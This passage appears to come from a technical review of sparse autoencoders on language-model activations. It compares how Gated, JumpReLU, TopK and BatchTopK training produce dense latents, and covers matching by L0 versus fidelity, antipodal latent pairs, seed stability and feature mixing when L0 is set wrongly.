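Histograms of SAEs with a mean L0 of about 70 help explain why the order depends on the cut-off. The JumpReLU and TopK histograms have a small separate peak of very frequent latents. The Gated histogram lacks this peak but has a "shoulder" of latents that fire on between 1% and 10% of tokens. Twenty latents that each fire on 30% of tokens produce an average of six firings per token, as do 200 latents that each fire on 3%. Replacing the 20 with the 200 would lower the number of latents above 10% by 20 and raise the number above 1% by 180. Smith and colleagues thought this kind of splitting might occur in Gated SAEs.

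In both studies, TopK SAEs have more latents than Gated SAEs in the highest frequency range. This makes it unlikely that the missing auxiliary loss explains Anthropic's result, because the Gemma TopK SAEs were trained with one. Anthropic's Gated SAE had only eight latents with firing frequencies above 1%, while the Gated SAEs on Gemma had a visible group between 1% and 10%. The higher L0 on Gemma (about 70 versus 37) would raise frequencies by a factor of only about two at the same width, so the model, the width or the training details must account for some of the difference.

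The TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents, and the JumpReLU SAEs were trained without an auxiliary loss. The original Gated loss left around 40% of latents dead at layer 20, even though it was the only method compared that periodically re-initialised dead latents.

Gated SAEs trained with a modified loss avoided dead latents without re-initialisation. The modified loss uses the length-weighted L1 penalty and lets the auxiliary reconstruction term train the decoder. Both versions used the same gate, so the many dead latents at layer 20 came from the training procedure, not the gate.

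### One kind of function and two ways to train it

The comparison between Gated and JumpReLU SAEs separates the activation function from the penalty better than any other pair, because Gated SAEs with shared encoder directions are equivalent to JumpReLU SAEs. In such a Gated SAE, the magnitude path uses the gate's direction for latent $i$ multiplied by a factor $e^{r_i}$. Its pre-activation is then

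$$\pi_{mag,i}(x) = e^{r_i}\,\pi_{gate,i}(x) + \theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = b_{mag,i} - e^{r_i}\,b_{gate,i}.$$

Since $e^{r_i}$ is positive, the gate opens exactly when $\pi_{mag,i}$ is above $\theta_i$. The latent's value is then $\pi_{mag,i}$, as in a JumpReLU SAE with threshold $\theta_i$. For example, a scale factor $e^{r_i}$ of 2, a gate bias of −0.5 and a magnitude bias of 0.2 give a threshold of 1.2. If $\theta_i$ is negative, the ReLU on the magnitude path raises the threshold to zero.

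The different histograms on Gemma must therefore come from training, which still leaves several candidates:

- The Gated penalty grows with the gate's value, whereas the L0 penalty is the same for every firing.
- The Gated penalty trains the encoder's directions, whereas the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds.
- The Gated loss has an additional term that makes the gate values reconstruct the activation.
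- The modified Gated loss leaves the decoder columns free to change length, starting from 0.1, whereas the JumpReLU SAEs keep them at length one.

The dense latents in TopK SAEs don't help to choose between the first two candidates. Like JumpReLU, TopK has no penalty on the size of a firing and trains its encoder only on the reconstruction error, apart from the small auxiliary loss.

Anthropic's earlier experiment with the tanh penalty is more informative. That penalty trained the encoder but hardly increased with activation size for strong activations, and the resulting SAEs had latents with firing frequencies above 10%. This favours the first candidate explanation, the penalty's dependence on activation size, although the experiment used a different setup and didn't include Gated SAEs.

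A more direct test would be to train JumpReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty instead of an L0 penalty. It's a reasonable guess that the dense latents would mostly disappear, since such an SAE would be close to a Gated one, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues' comparison didn't test this combination. The opposite combination, a ReLU with an L0 penalty, isn't possible under their method because a ReLU has no learned threshold for the penalty to train.

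Rajamanoharan and colleagues also raise the possibility that JumpReLU SAEs need dense latents to achieve their better reconstructions. Gated SAEs might already be close to the best trade-off available without such latents, in which case removing the dense latents from a JumpReLU SAE would cancel its advantage. The later SAEs with the quadratic-frequency penalty are evidence against the strong form of this idea, since they lost their densest latents and still compared favourably with Gated SAEs.

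Changing the firing rule on finished weights also separates its effect from that of training. Gao and colleagues did this with ReLU SAEs trained under an L1 penalty. Training with a weak penalty and then applying TopK or a fixed threshold sometimes gave better reconstruction than reaching the same L0 with a stronger penalty. Part of the harm a strong L1 penalty does to reconstruction therefore arises during training, and applying a cut-off afterwards can avoid it. The experiment concerned reconstruction, but it suggests that two SAEs with a ReLU encoder and the same L0 could have different histograms depending on when the sparsity was imposed.

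### Matching by L0 or by fidelity

Two methods can usually be compared at equal L0 or equal fidelity, but not both. If L0 and width are equal, the histograms have the same mean frequency and can differ only in shape, but one SAE may reconstruct the activations much better. If fidelity is equal instead, the less efficient method needs more firings, which raises its average frequency regardless of how the firings are distributed across latents.

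Gated SAEs reconstruct less faithfully than JumpReLU SAEs at a given L0, so they fire more latents per token at equal fidelity. In the Gemma results, they have fewer latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens despite these extra firings, which strengthens that result. Their larger number of latents above 1% is weaker evidence, because the extra firings could account for some of it. The extra firings don't account for the shoulder, which also appears in the histograms at an L0 of about 70.

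In Anthropic's comparison, the standard and Gated SAEs have nearly equal L0, but the Gated SAE reconstructs better. A standard SAE would need a higher L0 to reconstruct as well, which would probably shift its histogram towards more frequent firing. The fourteenfold gap above a firing frequency of 0.1% should therefore be smaller between SAEs that reconstruct equally well.

JumpReLU SAEs are harder to match exactly on L0 because their usual penalty doesn't set it directly. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* criticises the Gemma comparison for using the JumpReLU SAEs closest to a desired sparsity, which meant that some direct comparisons were between SAEs with significantly different L0 values. This criticism applies to comparisons between pairs of SAEs and matters less for the frequency plots, which show a range of SAEs for each method.

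The mismatch in L0 can be large. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026), the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B had a $k$ of 32, while the JumpReLU SAEs settled at an L0 of about 100. JumpReLU explained 76.3% of the variance, compared with 68.1% for TopK and 68.0% for BatchTopK, but the paper rules out a direct comparison because of the difference in L0. Comparing firing frequencies would have the same problem, since at a width of about 32,000 the mean frequency is 0.1% for the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs and 0.3% for JumpReLU. In Anthropic's TopK runs, a smaller difference in L0 multiplied the number of features with frequencies above 1% by almost five.

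The same experiments varied the number of unique activations an SAE trained on while keeping the total number of training tokens fixed. For all three methods, reconstruction stopped improving much after 40 million unique activations. The rare end of the histogram may not have settled by then, because a feature that occurs on one token in 10 million would appear only about four times among 40 million activations, and learning it would barely change explained variance.

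Even matching L0 exactly may bias the comparison. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that activations have a correct L0, and that SAEs below it mix correlated features into the same latents. In one of its toy models, 50 features occur with probabilities from 34.5% down to 5%, and 11 are active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 mixed features together, most severely in the latents that tracked the most common features. Its squared error was still lower than that of an SAE that used the true feature directions at the same L0 (2.73 versus 4.88). Matching SAEs by reconstruction error can therefore favour one whose latents mix features.

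The same paper estimates that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is about 200 to 250. Anthropic's four SAEs had L0 values of 50 or less, and those in the Gemma 2 9B frequency plots were all below 100. The correct L0 may differ between models and layers, and the paper's method for finding it is approximate. But if the 2024 SAEs were too sparse, some of their most frequent latents may have represented mixtures of features, and the frequencies of those latents need not match that of any single feature.

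### Frequent latents and their share of the activation

Counting frequent latents doesn't measure how strongly they fire. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured firing strength across hundreds of SAEs with widths from 4,000 to 128,000. They define a latent's dominance on a token as its share of the sum of all latents' values on that token. In the median SAE, the ten most frequent latents accounted for 7.8% of the total and the top thirty for 13.0%, but in some SAEs the top ten accounted for more than 30%.

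Dominance tended to be higher in SAEs with lower L0. Among SAEs for GPT-2 small, this was true for 17 of 18 combinations of width and architecture. Zhang and Wang ask whether stronger sparsity splits features into finer units or mostly suppresses the less dominant latents. Some of the relationship is arithmetic. If ten latents fire on every token and all firings have the same size, they account for 10% of the total at an L0 of 100 and 50% at an L0 of 20, even though their own behaviour is the same. Comparing dominance between methods therefore requires matching L0 values, as comparing frequencies does.

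### Comparisons that include BatchTopK

*Sparse but Wrong* compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using Anthropic's January 2025 recipe for JumpReLU. The two behaved similarly at low L0. At high L0, JumpReLU was much better at detecting chosen concepts with a few latents, and its decoder columns were less similar to one another.

The paper suggests that BatchTopK's shared threshold may be too low for some latents and too high for others. In a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to represent single features more cleanly than at an L0 of 200, while others seemed to mix features more. If the threshold is wrong in both directions, some latents would fire too often and others too rarely. The mean frequency wouldn't show this, because the two errors would partly cancel.

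The learned thresholds differed too. BatchTopK's threshold was much higher than the JumpReLU thresholds, and it fell as L0 rose. The average JumpReLU threshold rose with L0, even though a higher threshold normally means fewer firings. The likely explanation lies in the encoder biases, which also rose. If $w_i$ is a latent's encoder row and $b_i$ its bias, the latent fires when

$$w_i \cdot x > \theta_i - b_i,$$

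so a higher threshold can go with more frequent firing if the bias rises by more. Thresholds alone are therefore a poor guide to firing frequency.

By the same formula, BatchTopK latents can have different cut-offs for the dot product $w_i \cdot x$. With a shared threshold of 5, a latent with a bias of 1 fires when the dot product exceeds 4, and a latent with a bias of −3 fires when it exceeds 8. But the bias also changes the latent's value, so adjusting its firing frequency this way shifts its measured strength too. ReLU latents have a similar limitation. BatchTopK's use of biases to set individual cut-offs may be one reason the encoder biases varied more in BatchTopK SAEs than in JumpReLU SAEs. The paper offers a related explanation: BatchTopK's threshold receives no gradient, so training can't coordinate it directly with the encoder.

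The encoder's design can also greatly affect how many latents are dead. *WriteSAE* (2026) trains SAEs on the internal state of recurrent language models, a fixed-size memory carried from token to token. With 2,048 latents, $k = 32$ and the same training budget, 80% of latents were dead with an ordinary flat encoder, compared with 32% with an encoder designed for the state's matrix structure. If dead latents account for almost none of the firings, live latents must fire on about 7.8% of tokens on average in the first case and 2.3% in the second. This is a 3.4-fold difference between SAEs with the same sparsity rule, width and L0.

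The paper concludes that the number of live latents depends on the encoder and not on the sparsity mechanism. The comparison of encoders supports the claim about the encoder. The claim about the sparsity mechanism may not hold in other settings, because it conflicts with the Gemma 2 9B results, where changing the loss made a large difference to dead latents in Gated SAEs.

*MetaSAEs* (2026) compares two SAEs trained with the same sparsity rule, BatchTopK with an L0 of 64, one of which had an additional penalty meant to make latents less decomposable. To measure firing without depending on the other tokens in a batch, it gave each latent its own threshold, chosen so that the latent fired about as often as under the batch rule. This preserves the histogram much better than a single shared threshold would, since a shared threshold need only preserve the mean.

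Over 35 million tokens, the two distributions closely matched in spread and shape. Equal L0 guarantees equal means but not similar shapes. In this case, adding a penalty on what the latents represent barely changed the histogram.

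## Whether dense latents come from the activations or the training method

When trained on the same Gemma 2 9B activations, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have a small cluster of latents that fire very often, while Gated SAEs don't. This suggests that dense latents come from the training method, though the Gated SAEs may still represent the same signals with latents that fire less often.

One hypothesis is that dense latents are a by-product of optimisation. Neither an L0 penalty nor the TopK rule specifically discourages a latent from firing on half of all tokens, and training may leave some latents in that state even if they track nothing in particular. The rival hypothesis is that the activations contain signals present on a large share of tokens, which an SAE needs dense latents to reconstruct well. The two hypotheses predict different results when someone changes one thing and trains again:

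| Change | If dense latents are a by-product | If they track signals in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed | dense latents in unrelated directions | dense latents in the same subspace |
| Dense latents' subspace removed from the activations | new dense latents elsewhere | few or no dense latents |
| Longer training | possibly fewer dense latents | about as many |
| Different text | similar frequencies | frequencies that follow how common the signals are |
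| Different sparsity mechanism | possibly no dense latents | the same signals, perhaps in less frequent latents |

A subspace here means all the vectors that a set of directions can produce in combination, such as a line or a plane.

These predictions don't fully separate the two hypotheses. Dense latents could be a by-product of the training method and still recur with every seed, for example if TopK always put them on the directions with the most variance. Both hypotheses could also be partly right, with the activations supplying the signals and the method determining how many latents represent them.

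### Latents in opposite pairs

Sun and colleagues studied dense latents mainly in the Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using the SAEs with about 16,000 latents. They also trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. Many dense latents had a partner pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. To measure this, they gave each latent the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

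where $w_i$ is the latent's encoder row and $d_i$ its decoder column. If both cosines are close to −1, the score is close to 1. Two near-identical latents would also score close to 1, but the researchers found no such duplicates. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. The same trend appeared in both kinds of SAE and both language models.

The pairs arise because a latent's value can't be negative, so a signal that varies on both sides of a midpoint needs one latent for each side. According to the earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the two latents in a pair never fire together, so their frequencies can't add up to more than 100%. The number of dense latents can therefore be up to twice the number of dense directions.

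The method also affects how often each latent in a pair fires. Suppose a signal is spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1, and a latent fires only when its value exceeds 0.2. If the decoder bias is at the midpoint, each latent in the pair fires on 40% of tokens. If the bias is at 0.5, the frequencies are 15% and 65%. If it is at −1, one latent can cover the whole line and fires on 90% of tokens. The signal is the same in all three cases, and the reconstructions are almost equally good. The workshop paper reports that dense latents are unusually similar in direction to the SAE's bias, so this effect may well matter in trained SAEs.

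### Retraining without the dense subspace

The most direct test is to remove the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations, then train a new SAE on what remains. Sun and colleagues did this for TopK SAEs of widths 16,384 and 32,768, which they had trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B using a billion tokens of web text. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents instead.

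The SAEs trained without the dense subspace still had to activate latents, but almost none of their latents were dense (firing on more than 10% of tokens), while the control SAEs did learn dense latents. This rules out the simplest by-product hypothesis, that TopK training produces dense latents whatever the activations contain.

A weakness of this control is that dense latents probably account for much more of the variance in the activations than an equal number of other latents, so the two removals differ in how much variance they remove as well as in density. A control that removed equally large but less dense signals would separate the two effects.

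Variance seems to explain only some dense latents, though. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, 2025), another workshop paper that preceded the joint study, reported that dense latents align with the principal directions of variance. The joint study found this to be only partly true. One pair of latents pointing in opposite directions reconstructed most of the first principal component, the direction with the most variance, but the other dense latents lay mostly outside the space spanned by the top five components. Changing the SAE's L0 and width neither removed the latents aligned with the first component nor produced many more.

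Longer training didn't remove dense latents either. Their number stabilized within about 100,000 steps. The researchers trained on one collection of web text and measured frequencies on another, so the density doesn't depend on the particular training documents. Measuring frequencies on code or text in another language would be a harder test.

The experiment shows that the signals in this subspace are necessary for dense latents to form, but not that they are sufficient. The Gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B had no such cluster even though they were trained on unmodified activations, and Gemma Scope 2's frequency penalty eliminated every latent above 10%. Running the removal experiment with Gated SAEs could show whether their latents between 1% and 10% depend on the same subspace.

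### What dense latents track

Sun and colleagues also looked for the functions of dense latents across the layers of Gemma 2 2B. They proposed six classes, each with an automatic test:

| Class | Signal | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | which of two ideas in the current text is active | over 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the expected direction |
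| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on the next token | over 20% of the encoder row's length in those directions |
| Alphabet | first letter of the next token | at least 90% of the 100 most promoted or suppressed tokens share a letter |
| Meaningful-word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | part of speech predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (chance is 0.5) |
| PCA | first principal component | cosine similarity above 0.75 |

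The signal for position latents would be dense because every token has a position, and predicting a full stop depends on how far into the sentence the token is.

The alphabet latents show that the same kind of signal can produce both dense and rare latents. In the final layer, one latent that promotes tokens beginning with "R" fires on 16% of tokens, while another, for tokens beginning with "Br", fires on only 0.6%. The researchers attribute this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a broad feature into narrower ones. Of the 114 alphabet latents in that layer, 21 were dense. These made up a fifth of the layer's dense latents, so it had about 105 in total, or 0.6% of the SAE's width. If training had split more of the letter features this finely, the layer would have had fewer dense latents, even with the same information in the activations.

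No one has found a fixed meaning for context-binding latents. In one text, a pair in layer 12 switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair switched between healthcare and a press conference. The researchers steered the model by adding one of the two directions to its activations, then used a second language model to judge which latent's examples the new text resembled. For the 11 pairs that steered most reliably, the answer was "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. These directions evidently affect what the model writes. They may hold whichever idea is currently active, or represent something general that is too abstract to describe.

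The encoder rows of nullspace latents lie partly in directions that the unembedding matrix, which converts the final activation into next-token scores, maps nearly to zero. Removing one pair of these latents made the model's predictions less spread out. This effect shrank substantially when the researchers froze the scaling in the model's final normalisation step, so the model seems to use the pair's direction to adjust its confidence. Nullspace latents made up 40% of the dense latents in layer 25.

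Across all layers, the six classes account for less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy combinations of sparse features. The number of latents with firing frequencies just above 5% and 10% jumped between early layers, while the numbers above 20% and 30% did not. The researchers attribute the jumps to variation in SAE training. Counts at the usual 10% cut-off may therefore depend more on training than counts at 30% do.

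### A stable subspace with changing latents

The workshop paper found that the dense subspace recurs across random seeds, while the individual latents do not. This is evidence that the subspace comes from the activations, at least for the method tested. But the number of latents that cover the subspace and how often each one fires can vary even when the subspace is stable.

A small example shows why. Suppose two features $a$ and $b$ point at right angles, always have strength 1 when present, and occur independently on 40% of tokens each. An SAE could represent them perfectly in at least three ways:

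| What the latents detect | Firing frequencies | Mean L0 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$; $b$ | 40%, 40% | 0.80 |
| only $a$; only $b$; both | 24%, 24%, 16% | 0.64 |
| either; only $a$; only $b$ | 64%, 24%, 24% | 1.12 |

In the last row, the first latent points along $a + b$ and the other two point in opposite directions along $a - b$. All three solutions span the same plane, but only the first solution's latents fire at the same frequencies as the features. An L0 penalty favours the second solution, but training can stop at different solutions depending on the seed. A dense latent's frequency may therefore not match that of any feature in the model, even when its subspace is real.

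Seeds also affect latents that are not dense. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. They used the same activations in the same order and varied only the initialisation. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if its decoder column had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any decoder column in that SAE. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The unstable latents still spanned similar subspaces across seeds.

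The unstable latents in GPT-2 fired rarely, with a mean frequency of 0.18% compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so this result doesn't replicate the finding about dense latents. The unstable latents' subspace was also large, with an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions the latents use) of about 60% of the activation's 768 dimensions. Two subspaces of that size overlap a great deal even by chance, so a recurring subspace of a few dozen dense directions would be stronger evidence.

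Gerasimov and colleagues also tested the mechanism on 32-dimensional synthetic activations. They gave each of 80 features its own direction and confined another 20 to a single plane. SAEs recovered the first group with almost every seed, but latents for features in the plane reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time. Crowding many features into a few dimensions is therefore enough to make individual latents unstable.

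The sparsity mechanism affected stability too. These were the results on GPT-2 at similar L0 values:

| Method | L0 | Unstable latents | Stable latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.3% | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 3.4% | 62.0% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 9.8% | 52.2% | 89.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 9.7% | 52.3% | 89.2% |

The L1 SAE was by far the most stable but had the worst reconstruction. This fits the earlier observation that an L1 penalty favours one aligned latent over several partly aligned ones. Raising $k$ from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share of TopK latents from 5.3% to 11.8%, so L0 also affects stability. Training for longer helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable with 10 billion tokens.

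Other choices may make SAEs more consistent. *Position* (2025) reports a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This score is a mean correlation between SAEs, so it isn't directly comparable with the shares above.

### Dense latents in a cross-layer transcoder

If dense signals come from the language model, they should also appear in networks with a different training objective. One such network is the cross-layer transcoder, which has sparse latents like an SAE, but each latent reads the activation at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and later layers. (An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.) A transcoder latent therefore represents a step in the model's computation rather than part of an activation, as an SAE latent does.

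In April 2025, Anthropic looked at the ten most frequent latents in a transcoder with 30 million latents and found plausible interpretations for six. Many tracked low-level properties of text, such as content words, newlines, commas or places where a sentence could end. Anthropic was surprised to find interpretable dense latents in such a wide transcoder, where it might have expected them to split into rarer ones. Because these latents remained dense, it suspected that all ten had some interpretable role.

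That last inference is weaker than the six interpretations. Even a meaningless dense latent can persist in a wide network, because nothing in training rewards splitting it. Ten latents are also a small sample, and the team presented its interpretations as informal best attempts.

The transcoder's dense latents did not form opposite pairs. The two most complementary in meaning, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for tokens that could, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. The latents for content words, newlines and commas had similarities of about 0.5. Anthropic points out that there is no reason to expect pairs here, because an SAE needs two latents to reconstruct both sides of a signal, but a model's response to one side need not be the opposite of its response to the other. Dense latents therefore appear under both training objectives, but the pairing seems to depend on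 what the network has to reconstruct.

### Interpretability at different values of k

The main objection to dense latents is that they are hard to interpret, and this difficulty varies with L0. The dozens of largely uninterpretable dense latents in Anthropic's June 2024 tests came from a TopK run with $k = 100$. The team was more satisfied with the most frequent latents in a run with $k = 20$ and 256,000 latents on an 18-layer model, and saw the difference as a reason to train sparser SAEs.

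Part of this difference comes from the cut-off. Raising $k$ from 20 to 100 multiplies the total number of firings by five, so a latent that fired on 2% of tokens could reach 10% without changing what it responds to. On logarithmic scales, extending a straight line through Anthropic's two counts for $k = 20$ gives an estimate of about 16 latents above 2%. "Dozens" is more than that, so a higher $k$ may also create new dense latents, but the estimate goes beyond the measured range and the runs may have differed in other ways.

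Poor interpretability doesn't show whether a latent comes from the activations or the training method. EleutherAI, a research group, compared two SAEs with 32,768 latents each and scored automatic explanations for more than 7,000 of the latents. Latents whose explanations scored low fired more often, whether or not they had a close match in the other SAE. Some frequent latents are therefore reproducible but hard to describe. Context-binding latents would fit this pattern, because an explanation drawn from many unrelated texts would be vague.

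A high interpretability score doesn't prove that a latent is a real feature either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Some of the latents still received high interpretability scores, although few recurred across seeds. Removing a direction or steering with it provides better evidence, because this can show whether the model uses the direction.

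### What a wrongly chosen L0 does to frequencies

Some dense latents may be hard to interpret because the SAE has the wrong L0. *Sparse but Wrong*, by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, tests this first in a toy model with five features at right angles, each present on 40% of inputs, so two are active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, latents mixed features only when the features were correlated. If one feature tended to occur with the other four, the latents for those four each absorbed some of its direction. If it tended to occur without them, those latents absorbed some of the opposite direction.

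The paper also proves that too small a budget rewards mixing. Let $A$ be the event that latent $i$ fires while feature $j$ is present but its latent doesn't make the top $k$. Starting from correct latents, tilt latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$ by an amount $\varepsilon$. The expected squared error then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[\,m_i m_j \mid A\,],$$

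where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. Both are positive, so the error falls. Latent $i$ is firing anyway, and it can now supply some of the feature that the budget left out.

The proof assumes an SAE without biases, which probably explains why it predicts a positive mixture even where the toy model shows a negative one or none. A decoder bias can add the average amount of the missing feature to every reconstruction, so latent $i$ only has to correct for the difference from that average when it fires. The difference is positive if the two features are positively correlated, negative if they are negatively correlated, and zero if they are independent.

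In one of the paper's examples, feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%, and only one latent may fire at a time. If each latent tracks one feature, the average error is 0.4. If the second latent instead points along the sum of the two features, the error is zero, because one latent fires for feature 1 alone and the other fires for the combination. Each latent then fires on 40% of inputs, so neither matches feature 1's frequency of 80%.

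Setting L0 too high can instead push latents over the cut-off for dense latents without any dense signal behind them. In the larger toy model, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 18 learned some degenerate mixtures but still got many latents right, while at an L0 of 5 every latent was affected. Since firing frequencies sum to L0, the latents fired on an average of 36% of inputs at an L0 of 18 and 10% at an L0 of 5, compared with about 20% at the true L0.

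Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at a range of L0 values. They used more than 100 classification tasks to test how well a few latents could detect a chosen concept. Performance peaked at an L0 of about 200 in both models. Below roughly that level, the decoder columns rapidly became more similar to one another as L0 fell. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. By this standard, their latents mix correlated features, so their firing frequencies are unreliable estimates of how common single features are.

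This result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's preference for $k = 20$ over $k = 100$. The correct L0 may have been lower for Anthropic's model, or its dense latents at $k = 100$ may have tracked real signals that nobody could describe. The evaluations also differed. Anthropic's blind scoring left out the weakest activations, where mixed features would be easiest to notice. A latent that mostly tracks one feature but slightly mixes in several others could look clean in the examples that activate it most strongly.

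The L0 used early in training also affects which latents an SAE learns. In the larger toy model, SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and moved gradually to the correct L0 of 11 learned the right features. SAEs that started at 2 and rose to 11 kept many incorrect latents, though they spent only the last 5,000 of 30,000 steps at the final value. Two SAEs with the same width, activations and final L0 can therefore learn different latents, with different firing frequencies, if they start training at different L0s.
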